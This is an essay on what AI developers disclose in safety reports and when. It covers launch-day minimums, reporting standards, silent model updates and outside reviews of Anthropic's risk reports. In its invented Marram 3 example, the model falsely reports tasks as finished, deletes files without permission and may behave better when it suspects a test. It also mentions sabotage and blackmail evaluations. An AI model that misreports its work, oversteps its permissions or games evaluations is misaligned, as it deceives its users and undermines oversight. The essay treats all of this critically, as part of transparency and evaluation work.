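But the argument for delay mostly doesn't apply to AI safety reports. Withholding the details of a software flaw protects users who can't yet install a fix. When OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card more than two months late, the delay didn't protect the model's users. They had less information about the risks, and the company avoided questions about its results while the model was in the news.

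Software security also has someone other than the vendor to enforce the deadline. Project Zero publishes on day 90 whether or not Apple or Samsung is ready. An AI developer usually finds the problem, fixes it and decides when to publish, so nobody else can release the results if the developer stays silent. Outside evaluators could enforce a deadline, but only if their contracts let them publish without the developer's approval.

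Some findings about a model do call for withholding, because the details would help someone cause harm:

- **A jailbreak that still works.** The developer should keep the prompt secret while it repairs the safeguard, but can report that testers got through and how often. A deadline makes sense here, because a fix is possible.
- **Flaws that the model has found in other companies' software.** Ordinary coordinated disclosure applies. The developer should tell the vendor first and publish the details once users have had time to install a patch.
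- **Instructions for making a biological weapon.** No patch will ever make these safe to publish, so the developer should withhold them indefinitely and show them only to government testers or other trusted experts. It can still publish the test's name, the score and the resulting risk rating.

In all three cases the developer can publish the finding and needs to withhold only the dangerous details. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-6 Astra when it published the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity but withheld parts of its report on safeguards. Few other findings meet this standard. If a model misleads users about what it has done, or its reasoning has become harder to monitor, customers can use that information to decide how much to trust it, while an attacker learns little from a failure rate.

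Open-weight models are harder to deal with because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Keeping a jailbreak secret might delay its misuse, but it won't remove the weakness. The developer therefore has to look for such weaknesses before release, while it can still fix them or decide not to publish the weights.

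## What should a launch document contain if the full analysis comes later?

On launch day, a developer should publish the findings behind its decision to release, the weaknesses that early users need to know about, and a dated list of the work it hasn't finished. This fits on about one page. Methods, minor results and slow experiments can wait for the full report, but much less can wait if people can download the model and run it themselves.

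### Four questions for sorting findings

Shortly before a release, a developer has some finished tests, some that are still running and some it may never start. Four questions help it decide what to publish first:

- Did the decision to release rest on this finding?
- Does a reader need it for a choice in the first days?
- Can the developer undo the release?
- Would publishing it now help someone cause harm?

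Any finding a developer relied on in deciding to release a model existed before launch, so the launch document can at least summarize it. OpenAI did not meet this standard with GPT-4o, because it published the model's risk ratings only after the release. Its own rule made the release depend on those ratings, so either OpenAI had them in May 2024 and could have published them with the model, or it had broken the rule.

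If a decision rests on what the developer doesn't know, the launch document should say so. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with stricter protections and explained the uncertainty in the launch document.

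If a launch document only had to cover the decision, a developer that tested very little could publish very little. The document therefore also has to list the tests the developer skipped.

Customers may need findings that played no part in the release decision. A company that wants a model to read its email needs to know how often prompt injections succeed, even if nobody discussed this when approving the release. Hardly anyone's choices in the first week depend on how much energy training used. A document that covered every reader's choices would have to include almost everything, so a workable limit is to cover the uses that the developer advertises at launch and the choices that are hard to reverse, such as letting an agent delete files.

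A developer can leave more testing until after launch if it can still change or withdraw the model. OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers, so if it learns something alarming it can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. But withdrawal doesn't reverse harm that has already happened, so even a hosted model needs its most serious tests before launch.

How much detail to publish depends partly on whether it could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving hazardous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division for models that companies use internally, with a general summary for the public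 and sensitive details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

They also acknowledge that disclosure can damage a developer's reputation, and that publishing only a summary won't fully prevent this. Embarrassment is not a reason to withhold a finding, because that decision concerns harm to other people.

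UK AISI's work on Astra shows how the questions apply to a single test. Customers who planned to give Astra internet access needed to know at once that it sometimes went after targets outside a simulated hacking exercise, so that result belonged on the first page. Because OpenAI could still restrict the model, the results of the institute's follow-up experiments could wait, as long as readers knew the experiments were running.

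### What existing proposals treat as the minimum

Three recent proposals separate essential information about AI tests from useful extras, although none was designed for a launch document with parts missing.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a fuller version. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for also including all or most of the rest. Its three lead authors independently expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final version on two real reports to see whether they reached similar scores.

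STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. All the required information must also be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the original paper about the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, for example, or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three reports predate STREAM, so these results reflect ordinary practice in spring 2025, not how well companies follow the standard.

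Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how a correct score can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

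*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) takes a more permissive approach. It describes a public database that gathers test results from many sources and flags missing information, but no field is compulsory. A result counts as repeatable only if it is reported with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum output length. Tests of agents must also be reported with the plan and limits of the run. The researchers based the framework on 730 recommendations from a review of 52 papers, and refined the tool through interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations.

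Common practice falls short of even this low standard. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one of the required settings. Where a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers had reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders about 17%. These omissions matter because scores can depend heavily on the set-up. Two organizations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same general-knowledge benchmark.

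The third proposal, from the earlier paper by Charnock and colleagues on access for outside evaluators, sets three tiers of disclosure (minimal, substantial and comprehensive) for training data, deployment set-up, internal test results and safeguards. The researchers based the tiers on published evaluation reports, other research and discussions with experts, then matched them to the EU's Code of Practice. Evaluators can receive this material under confidentiality agreements, so a developer can't simply publish it all.

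| | STREAM's minimum | Evaluation Cards (all optional) | Lowest tier for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the released one | Differences between the tested model and the deployed system | Not listed, but evaluators can test checkpoints themselves |
| Results | Main score with a margin of error, and a human score or the reason for omitting one | Score, with the settings needed to repeat the test | Statements about internal results, including conflicting ones |
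| Safeguards | Which were active during the test, and whether testers tried to get around them | Changes to the model or set-up during the test | A list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and types of incident tracked |
| Conclusion | The risk level, how it affected the developer's decisions, and what would have changed it | How the conclusion follows from the results and decision criteria | Not listed |
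| Doubts | Notable disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results | Disputes over interpretation, and limits on time, budget or access | Not listed |

The proposals differ because they serve different purposes. STREAM helps an expert judge a test, Evaluation Cards help someone compare or repeat it, and the evaluator tiers help a tester plan new ones. A list of safeguards may be enough to start planning, but Charnock and colleagues also include figures on how well the filters work at their lowest overall level of access, because the EU's Code expects evaluators to judge whether safeguards are effective. Customers also have reason to want those figures, so they can judge the safeguards for themselves.

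None of the three has an item for tests still running or for the date of a later report. All three are meant for evidence a developer already has. The closest precedents for those items are in other fields, such as the cyberattack notices the SEC requires from companies and Project Zero's public deadlines.

### A minimum for launch day

The list below combines ideas from the three proposals, the four sorting questions and the practices of other fields. No law or published standard contains it.

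| Item | Why it belongs in the launch document | What may wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested and version released | A result may not apply to a model that changed after the test | A detailed comparison of the versions |
| Reasons for release | The developer had them before launch, and readers can compare them with the evidence | The full argument |
| Result against each threshold in the safety framework | Readers can see which dangers the developer found, ruled out or could not rule out | Full methods and secondary scores |
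| Safeguards in force | Customers need to know what protection they have and what they must add | Technical design, some of which should stay secret |
| Worst known failures and regressions | These affect what people should let the model do from the first day | Milder failures and the analysis of causes |
| Outside testers and their access | Three days of testing deserves less weight than four weeks | The testers' full reports |
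| Tests unfinished or skipped | Otherwise readers may assume that the model passed | The results |
| Date of the full report | Readers know when to return and can tell if it is late | Nothing |

The right-hand column applies only to work that is unfinished on launch day. A developer that has already written up its full methods should publish them then. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to report the tested version, regressions, unfinished tests or the date of a later report.

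For each threshold, the developer should say whether the model reached it, didn't reach it or might have reached it. It should put the main score beside the threshold, with the test's format and a human score if there is one. A human score would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro's results easier to interpret. If the format could affect the result, the developer should explain how. OpenAI said that o3's virology test asked for a single answer, but not that this easier format might hide an improvement. The developer should also say how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. In the card for o1, OpenAI warned that the results were a lower bound because better prompting or further training could reveal more.

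A single risk rating may not show customers whether a model is safe by itself or depends on its safeguards. According to Samadi, Meta's report on its Muse Spark model assessed the risk with and without safeguards. Meta judged that the model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable once they were in place.

The item on failures is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can choose failures that sound harmless. Setting the selection rule before testing would make this harder. For example, the developer could commit to publishing the worst result in each area and every clear decline since the previous model. Outside testers could also each choose one finding and describe it in their own words.

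The page should take little extra work, since whoever approves the release needs nearly all of this information anyway. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Short answers help if the people writing the document are also repairing safeguards during the last week before launch.

### An example

Marram 3, its developer Dunlin and all the figures are invented. Dunlin runs the model on its own servers, and its safety framework has thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research.

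| Item | Marram 3 launch document, 2 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Version | Released: snapshot 0226. The hacking, research and office tests used this version. The biology test used a checkpoint from 12 February. On 60 of the same questions, the released version scored 2 points higher. |
| Reasons for release | Marram 3 reached no threshold in finished tests. A laboratory study is still running, so Dunlin is applying its high-risk biology safeguards as a precaution. |
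| Biology threshold | Not reached in the written test, but not ruled out. Score: 41% on 150 questions that require every correct answer (95% confidence interval 33% to 49%). Threshold: 52%, the average of 24 expert virologists. |
| Hacking threshold | Not reached. Marram 3 broke into none of five hardened practice networks in 50 attempts. Threshold: one success. |
| AI research threshold | Not reached. Marram 3 completed 3 of 20 week-long tasks. Dunlin's engineers completed 13. Threshold: half the engineers' total. |
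| Safeguards | A filter blocked 968 of 1,000 dangerous biology requests and 6 of 1,500 harmless ones. One known jailbreak still works in 4 of 200 attempts. Dunlin is withholding the prompt until it releases a fix, due 16 March. |
| Worst failures | In 31 of 500 simulated office tasks, Marram 3 reported work as finished when it wasn't (Marram 2: 14). In 4 tasks it deleted files without asking. Require approval before it deletes anything. |
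| Outside testers | One laboratory had 8 business days with a near-final version, without filters, and could read the model's reasoning. It chose its own tests and wrote this sentence: "We could not rule out that the model behaves better when it suspects a test." |
| Unfinished | A laboratory study of 40 novices, half of them using Marram 3. Results due 30 April. If the model's users complete at least 20 percentage points more of the steps, Dunlin will limit biology answers to vetted customers. |
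| Skipped | Further training on dangerous material, because customers cannot retrain this model. |
| Full report | 14 May 2027 |

Readers need the number of questions to know how much the biology score shows. The approximate 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 41% on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the top of the range is about 49%, below the 52% threshold. With only 40 questions, the margin would be 15 points, and the range would extend above the threshold. The margin accounts only for chance variation between questions, not for a test that measures the wrong skill, which is why Dunlin is also running the laboratory study.

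The hacking result is weaker than it looks. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 6% for 50 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Readers can work this out if the developer reports "none in 50 attempts", whereas "the model cannot break into hardened networks" would be a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

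Dunlin has committed to what it will do if the laboratory study goes badly. Without that commitment, it could see a bad result and then decide that the study had never been important. STREAM gives full credit on this point only if the developer also reports whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider.

The document leaves out coding scores, training data and most of the testing methods. Dunlin would surely advertise the coding scores elsewhere for any programmers who want them on the first day. It can add the methods in May because few customers need them in March to decide whether to use the model.

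### When people can download the weights

If Dunlin released Marram 3's weights, this launch document would no longer be adequate. The biology filter runs on Dunlin's servers, so it wouldn't cover copies run elsewhere. Anyone could train the model further on dangerous material, so Dunlin could not justify skipping a test of such training. If the laboratory study produced worrying results in April, the company could not restrict the copies people had downloaded in March.

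The study would therefore have to finish before release. For an open-weight model, any unfinished test that could change the release decision is a reason to delay the launch, and listing it as "unfinished" is not enough. Other work can wait, such as comparing coding scores or analyzing why the model makes a harmless error.

STREAM's minimum includes a forecast of how much a model's performance might improve with better techniques over the next three to six months. Developers of open-weight models must also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead, because outsiders will keep finding ways to make the model more capable. A model just below a threshold at launch may cross it within that time without any further work by its developer.

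The companies that build products on the model also need different information, because they have to supply many of the safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a "safety card" that covers which earlier models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performs in realistic safety tests. The earlier models matter because developers often train on text that another model wrote, which can pass on that model's weaknesses. A company that doesn't know which models were involved may not know where to look for those weaknesses.

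A launch document should include the model's usage rules, but the developer shouldn't count them as a safeguard against someone who intends harm. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy in their documentation or licence, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which generally give developers little legal basis for restricting use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their model cards or licences. Even when a rule is legally binding, the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

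Public testing of an open-weight model can't inform the decision to release it, because the testing starts only after the release, which is irreversible. This weakens the argument for asking less of open-weight developers on the grounds that anyone can test their models from the first day without permission. That access does help research, since outside researchers depend less on the developer's account and can keep studying the same version for years.

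Small developers also can't always afford expert comparisons or laboratory studies. STREAM allows a developer whose model is well behind the leaders to show instead that a more capable model scores higher on the same test. This is sensible if the stronger model can already be downloaded, because the new one then adds little danger, but it is less convincing if the stronger model is available only with filters. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that comparing models only with each other can obscure how dangerous all of them have become.

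### Would the minimum become a ceiling?

A company that now publishes 70 pages might decide that one page is enough. Ghosh and colleagues see a related danger in their own database, because developers may present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. Partly for this reason, the researchers assign no grades or pass marks, but they accept that they can't fully prevent the misreading. They also worry that a fixed list will preserve today's ideas about what matters.

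Experience under SB 53 is mildly reassuring. The law requires little, but in the year it took effect OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish far more than the minimum. However, both are large companies that want a reputation for safety, and less than a year is too short to show what they would do if that reputation mattered less to them or competition got tougher.

The list can limit the damage. It allows only unfinished work to wait, so a developer can't use the short document as an excuse to withhold a report it has already written. Including a date commits the developer to publishing the full report. The item on worst failures doesn't specify particular dangers, so it can cover one that nobody had thought of when the list was written. The minimum would also raise the standard from spring 2025 in some respects, since none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied specified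 what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

A launch document also can't make a developer's claims trustworthy by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. It proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential evidence and publish a summary, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. If such audits become common, the result could go in the row for outside testers. Until then, readers have to take most of the numbers on trust, whether the document is one page long or 300.

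### Would a short summary mislead?

A scorecard is quick to read, but Samadi warns that readers may remember the overall rating and forget which risk it referred to and how the developer tested for it. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because its highest rating in any category was medium, for persuasion. Samadi makes a similar point about Gemini 3 Pro. In its short model card, Google reports that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but the definitions and most of the reasoning are in a separate report, which people may never see.

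Samadi notes that a longer document can be harder to understand, and that a comprehensive report can inspire confidence before readers have grasped its limits. Most people will see only a summary anyway. If the developer doesn't write a careful one, the summary they see will be a headline, as happened with the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test.

The best protection against misreading is to keep each number in the same sentence or table row as the conditions needed to interpret it. The blackmail rate, for example, is much harder to misread with the words "in a fictional scenario" beside it. Ghosh and colleagues do something similar in the non-specialist version of their database, where the notes on each benchmark cover what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

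Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach explicit assumptions to their findings and withdraw a finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Dunlin's biology rating, for example, rests on the assumptions that the filter is running and that customers can't retrain the model. If Dunlin later offered retraining as a paid service, the rating would no longer be valid, even though the model hadn't changed.

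A developer can also test the summary before publishing it. It could give the summary to a few customers and journalists under embargo, ask them what they would let the model do, and compare their answers with those of staff who have read all the evidence. If the outsiders are much more confident in the model than the staff are, the summary needs rewriting. This would take a day or two and cost very little compared with the safety tests.

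## How can readers be sure the later report arrives and matches the model?

If the developer gave a date for a promised report, readers can tell whether it has arrived, and they can catch later edits if somebody keeps copies. But nobody outside the company can yet confirm that the model in a report is the one people are using. Mistakes in the analysis are the hardest to catch. In the best-documented case, an outside evaluator had eleven weeks of private access before it said publicly that an important statement was too reassuring.

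### Reports that never come

A due date achieves little if missing it has no consequences. The studies the FDA required of drug companies in 2018 had due dates, but after six years the companies had fulfilled only about a third of them. The EU's interim report offers better protection because the full version is due to a regulator 15 business days later, but the public may never see either document.

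For a public report, a large developer could write the due date into its safety framework. It would then violate SB 53 if it missed the date, although the penalty is small for such a company. To give itself a stronger reason to publish on time, the developer could promise to treat the model as having reached any threshold that the missing tests concern, and to apply all the matching restrictions, until the full report is out. Its customers would then have a reason to complain about a delay.

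Outside evaluators can also check whether a report changes after they review it. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and a revision it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision, and promised another review if the final text differed enough to change its opinion.

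In May, METR (2026) made the same promise about part of Anthropic's first company-wide risk report. It gave no date for the update, but readers learned from someone other than Anthropic that a revision was coming. METR also kept its review of the original text online and recommended that version to readers. Otherwise, readers comparing the criticism with Anthropic's revised report might have thought METR had made it up.

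### Text that changes after publication

OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, but some entries leave out the information readers most need. When OpenAI corrected the model's health scores on 22 September, it didn't include the old scores in the log, so readers have to find a saved copy of the card to see how large the error was. OpenAI handled another change that day better. After updating some of its alignment tests, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and pointed to them from the main text, apparently leaving the original results in place.

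A useful entry would give the old figure, the new one, the cause of the error, and whether the correction changed any conclusion. It should appear wherever the error did. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that xAI used the Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. That was honest, but someone relying on an older document has little reason to open the card for a newer model.

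Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a permanent identifier for each safety flaw that a developer has fixed, to complement the CVE numbers that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. A customer could then search several documents for the same flaw, even if each described it differently.

Readers can't tell from a developer's own log whether it is complete, so someone else has to keep copies. ConductAtlas (2026) stores successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, each with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Between the copies of 2 and 5 September 2026, OpenAI updated some links, one of which now led to the safety overview for Astra. The change was trivial, but OpenAI was still editing the page more than a year after GPT-5 came out. Without the older copy, readers could not have known that only the links had changed.

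Reviews of a card also go out of date when the developer changes the card. OpenAI made its first logged changes to the Astra card some time after publishing it, and Mowshowitz reviewed the GPT-6.2 card in less time than that. Reviewers who work that fast should give the date of the version they read.

### Which model does the report describe?

Developers often sell access to a model under a general name and later change which version the name refers to, so even an accurate report published on time can describe a version that its readers no longer get. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published when the older models launched.

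Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to an AI system that materially affects what users experience and that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may keep the same model but change the filters, the system prompt, or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, on how well outsiders can follow such changes. The scorecard had 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The mean score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, at 23, and Meta lowest, at 8. Cohere scored 22 but earned a slightly larger share of its possible points than OpenAI, because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

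| What an outsider could find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to choose one version that won't change | 5 |
| A list of the version each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the version served is the one tested | 0 |

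OpenAI's roughly 40-page GPT-5 card, for example, gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers can request a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic was the only company to name the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit. Anthropic wrote in its Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including some with safeguards removed. Customers can't tell from those scores how the released version did by itself, though taking the highest score is a sensible precaution.

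The last two rows of the table need different remedies. Any developer could name the tested snapshot in one line, but proving that it serves that snapshot is much harder. Users have to trust the provider that the model name returned with each answer is accurate, and that name doesn't identify the filters or the system prompt. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest to offering proof. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, though remote users still have to trust it to run the version it names.

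Replicate was one of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall scored separately on four criteria. Six hosts met three of the four, but a hosted product can still differ considerably from the one in the developer's card. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Numerical precision can affect a model's answers, and only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

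Even the right snapshot may behave differently under different settings. In the card for its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, to match most use, and capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Readers who want to compare a safety score with their own results need to know the setting as well as the version.

### How far to trust the scorecard

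One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score independently, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little. The paper also gives the number of companies that document changes in behaviour for each version as both three and four.

The zeros are more reliable than the ranking. For every question on which all the companies scored zero, the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for a counterexample and found none. But they used only public evidence and ordinary customer access, so a zero means that outsiders couldn't confirm the match. The company may still have kept perfect internal records. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI published the Astra card.

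Outsiders who want to test a served model may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, despite the company's high score for transparency. The others mostly forbid using the service to compete with the provider. That is a reasonable way to prevent copying, but it is worrying for a researcher who also works for a rival. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

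### Which changes should require a new report?

Laws often require an update after a "substantial" or "material" change without defining the term. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers, each with its own duty:

- If a model's abilities or refusals change beyond a set amount, or it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before, the developer must evaluate it again in full.
- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set amount, the developer must update the documentation.
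- If the developer changes a filter, system prompt, tool or other part of the surrounding system, it must record the change publicly within a fixed time.

The third is probably the most useful for a launch document, because developers can check it without running any tests, and customers can't see most of these changes themselves. It is also practical. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic logged a safeguard change that it might otherwise have made quietly. But a company that adjusts its system prompt every few days would fill the log with trivial entries, so it should mark the ones that affect safety. Only two of the nine companies marked such entries in their release notes.

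The first two triggers depend on where regulators set the limits, and the paper's numbers are only illustrative. A developer could also learn to keep its scores steady on the fixed prompts while the model changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

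A developer that promises a full report later should also keep the tested snapshot available for some time after the report comes out. In the invented example of Marram 3, the full report arrives 73 days after launch. GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 Astra after about the same interval. At that pace, a successor to Marram 3 would appear almost as soon as anyone could check the report.

### Are later reports more accurate?

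Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of whether extra time produces better analysis, because they aren't tied to the launch of any one model. They grew out of a pilot report in summer 2025 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) reviewed that pilot. The first company-wide report followed in February 2026 and the second in August.

METR found serious weaknesses in the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. That conclusion rested partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The time since release helped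 mainly by giving other people a chance to study the model.

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively worsened its assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The gap is a strong argument for later reports, because no launch document could have reported it before anyone had noticed it.

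The section on AI research is a less encouraging example. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

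METR read the private version and concluded that the public one had understated the acceleration. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

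Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which is the most important thing to report when an estimate is that close to a threshold. Anthropic had already written the more cautious version in August, so another month of analysis wouldn't have helped the public. The public waited 83 days for someone with access to the private text to correct the impression.

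### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day as its review. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of about 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

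METR's case rested on more than benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, outsiders can't judge how METR weighed the factors most likely to slow the process down.

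Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is believable, because a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and perhaps dangerous in their hands. METR's second report was probably more accurate than Anthropic's August statement, partly because it included newer models, but the redactions mean readers have to take more of it on trust. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full version, which would at least give someone outside the two organizations a chance to check it.

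METR's terms improved during the autumn. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Every outside evaluator should ask for that right, because readers can take redactions into account if they know about them.

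### Should reports follow a calendar instead of launches?

Reports on a regular schedule would cover unreleased models, which launch documents miss. AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) notes that the August report includes "Model 2", an internal model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had no plans to release. Staff could still use it to help build the next model.

Some risks also depend more on the company than on any one model, for example on how fast its AI research moves and how good its internal monitoring is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Readers can compare companies more fairly over a shared period than through cards that come out months apart.

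In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. He also points out that periodic reports mean another 186 pages to read every so often.

The main drawback is the wait. If a company releases models at a steady rate, publishes a report every T months and needs L months to write each one, then

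average wait = T/2 + L

If a developer published a safety report every six months and took one month to write it, which is roughly Anthropic's pattern, people would use a new model for four months on average, and seven at worst, before they could read anything about its safety. Quarterly reports would cut the average to two and a half months, which is still about as long as OpenAI took to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2.

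Launch documents can also be more up to date than the latest periodic report. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Both estimates were more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", and if Anthropic had stopped publishing cards, readers would have had to wait for the next risk report to see them.

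Mistakes in a periodic report can carry over to a card that relies on it. In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic referred readers to the February risk report for its reasoning about simpler chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, it revised its assessment of what appears to be the same category of risk. Readers need to know how old the report is and whether the developer has since learned anything that would change the conclusion.

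Developers should therefore keep the launch document and move only some of its contents to periodic reports. The launch document should cover the tested version, its failures and the reasons for releasing it. Internal models, trends across several models and the long arguments about shared safeguards fit better in a periodic report, and moving them there would also make the launch document shorter. If a developer learns something between reports that changes a conclusion, such as that a filter hasn't been working, it should publish a correction at once.

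Readers also need a safeguard against changes to the schedule, because the developer sets it. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes since February to the company's rules on which dates the reports cover, what it may redact and who reviews them. Those changes may all be improvements, but a company that can change the dates could do so to keep an awkward result out of a report. Such a change would be much easier to notice if every launch document gave the date of the next periodic report.
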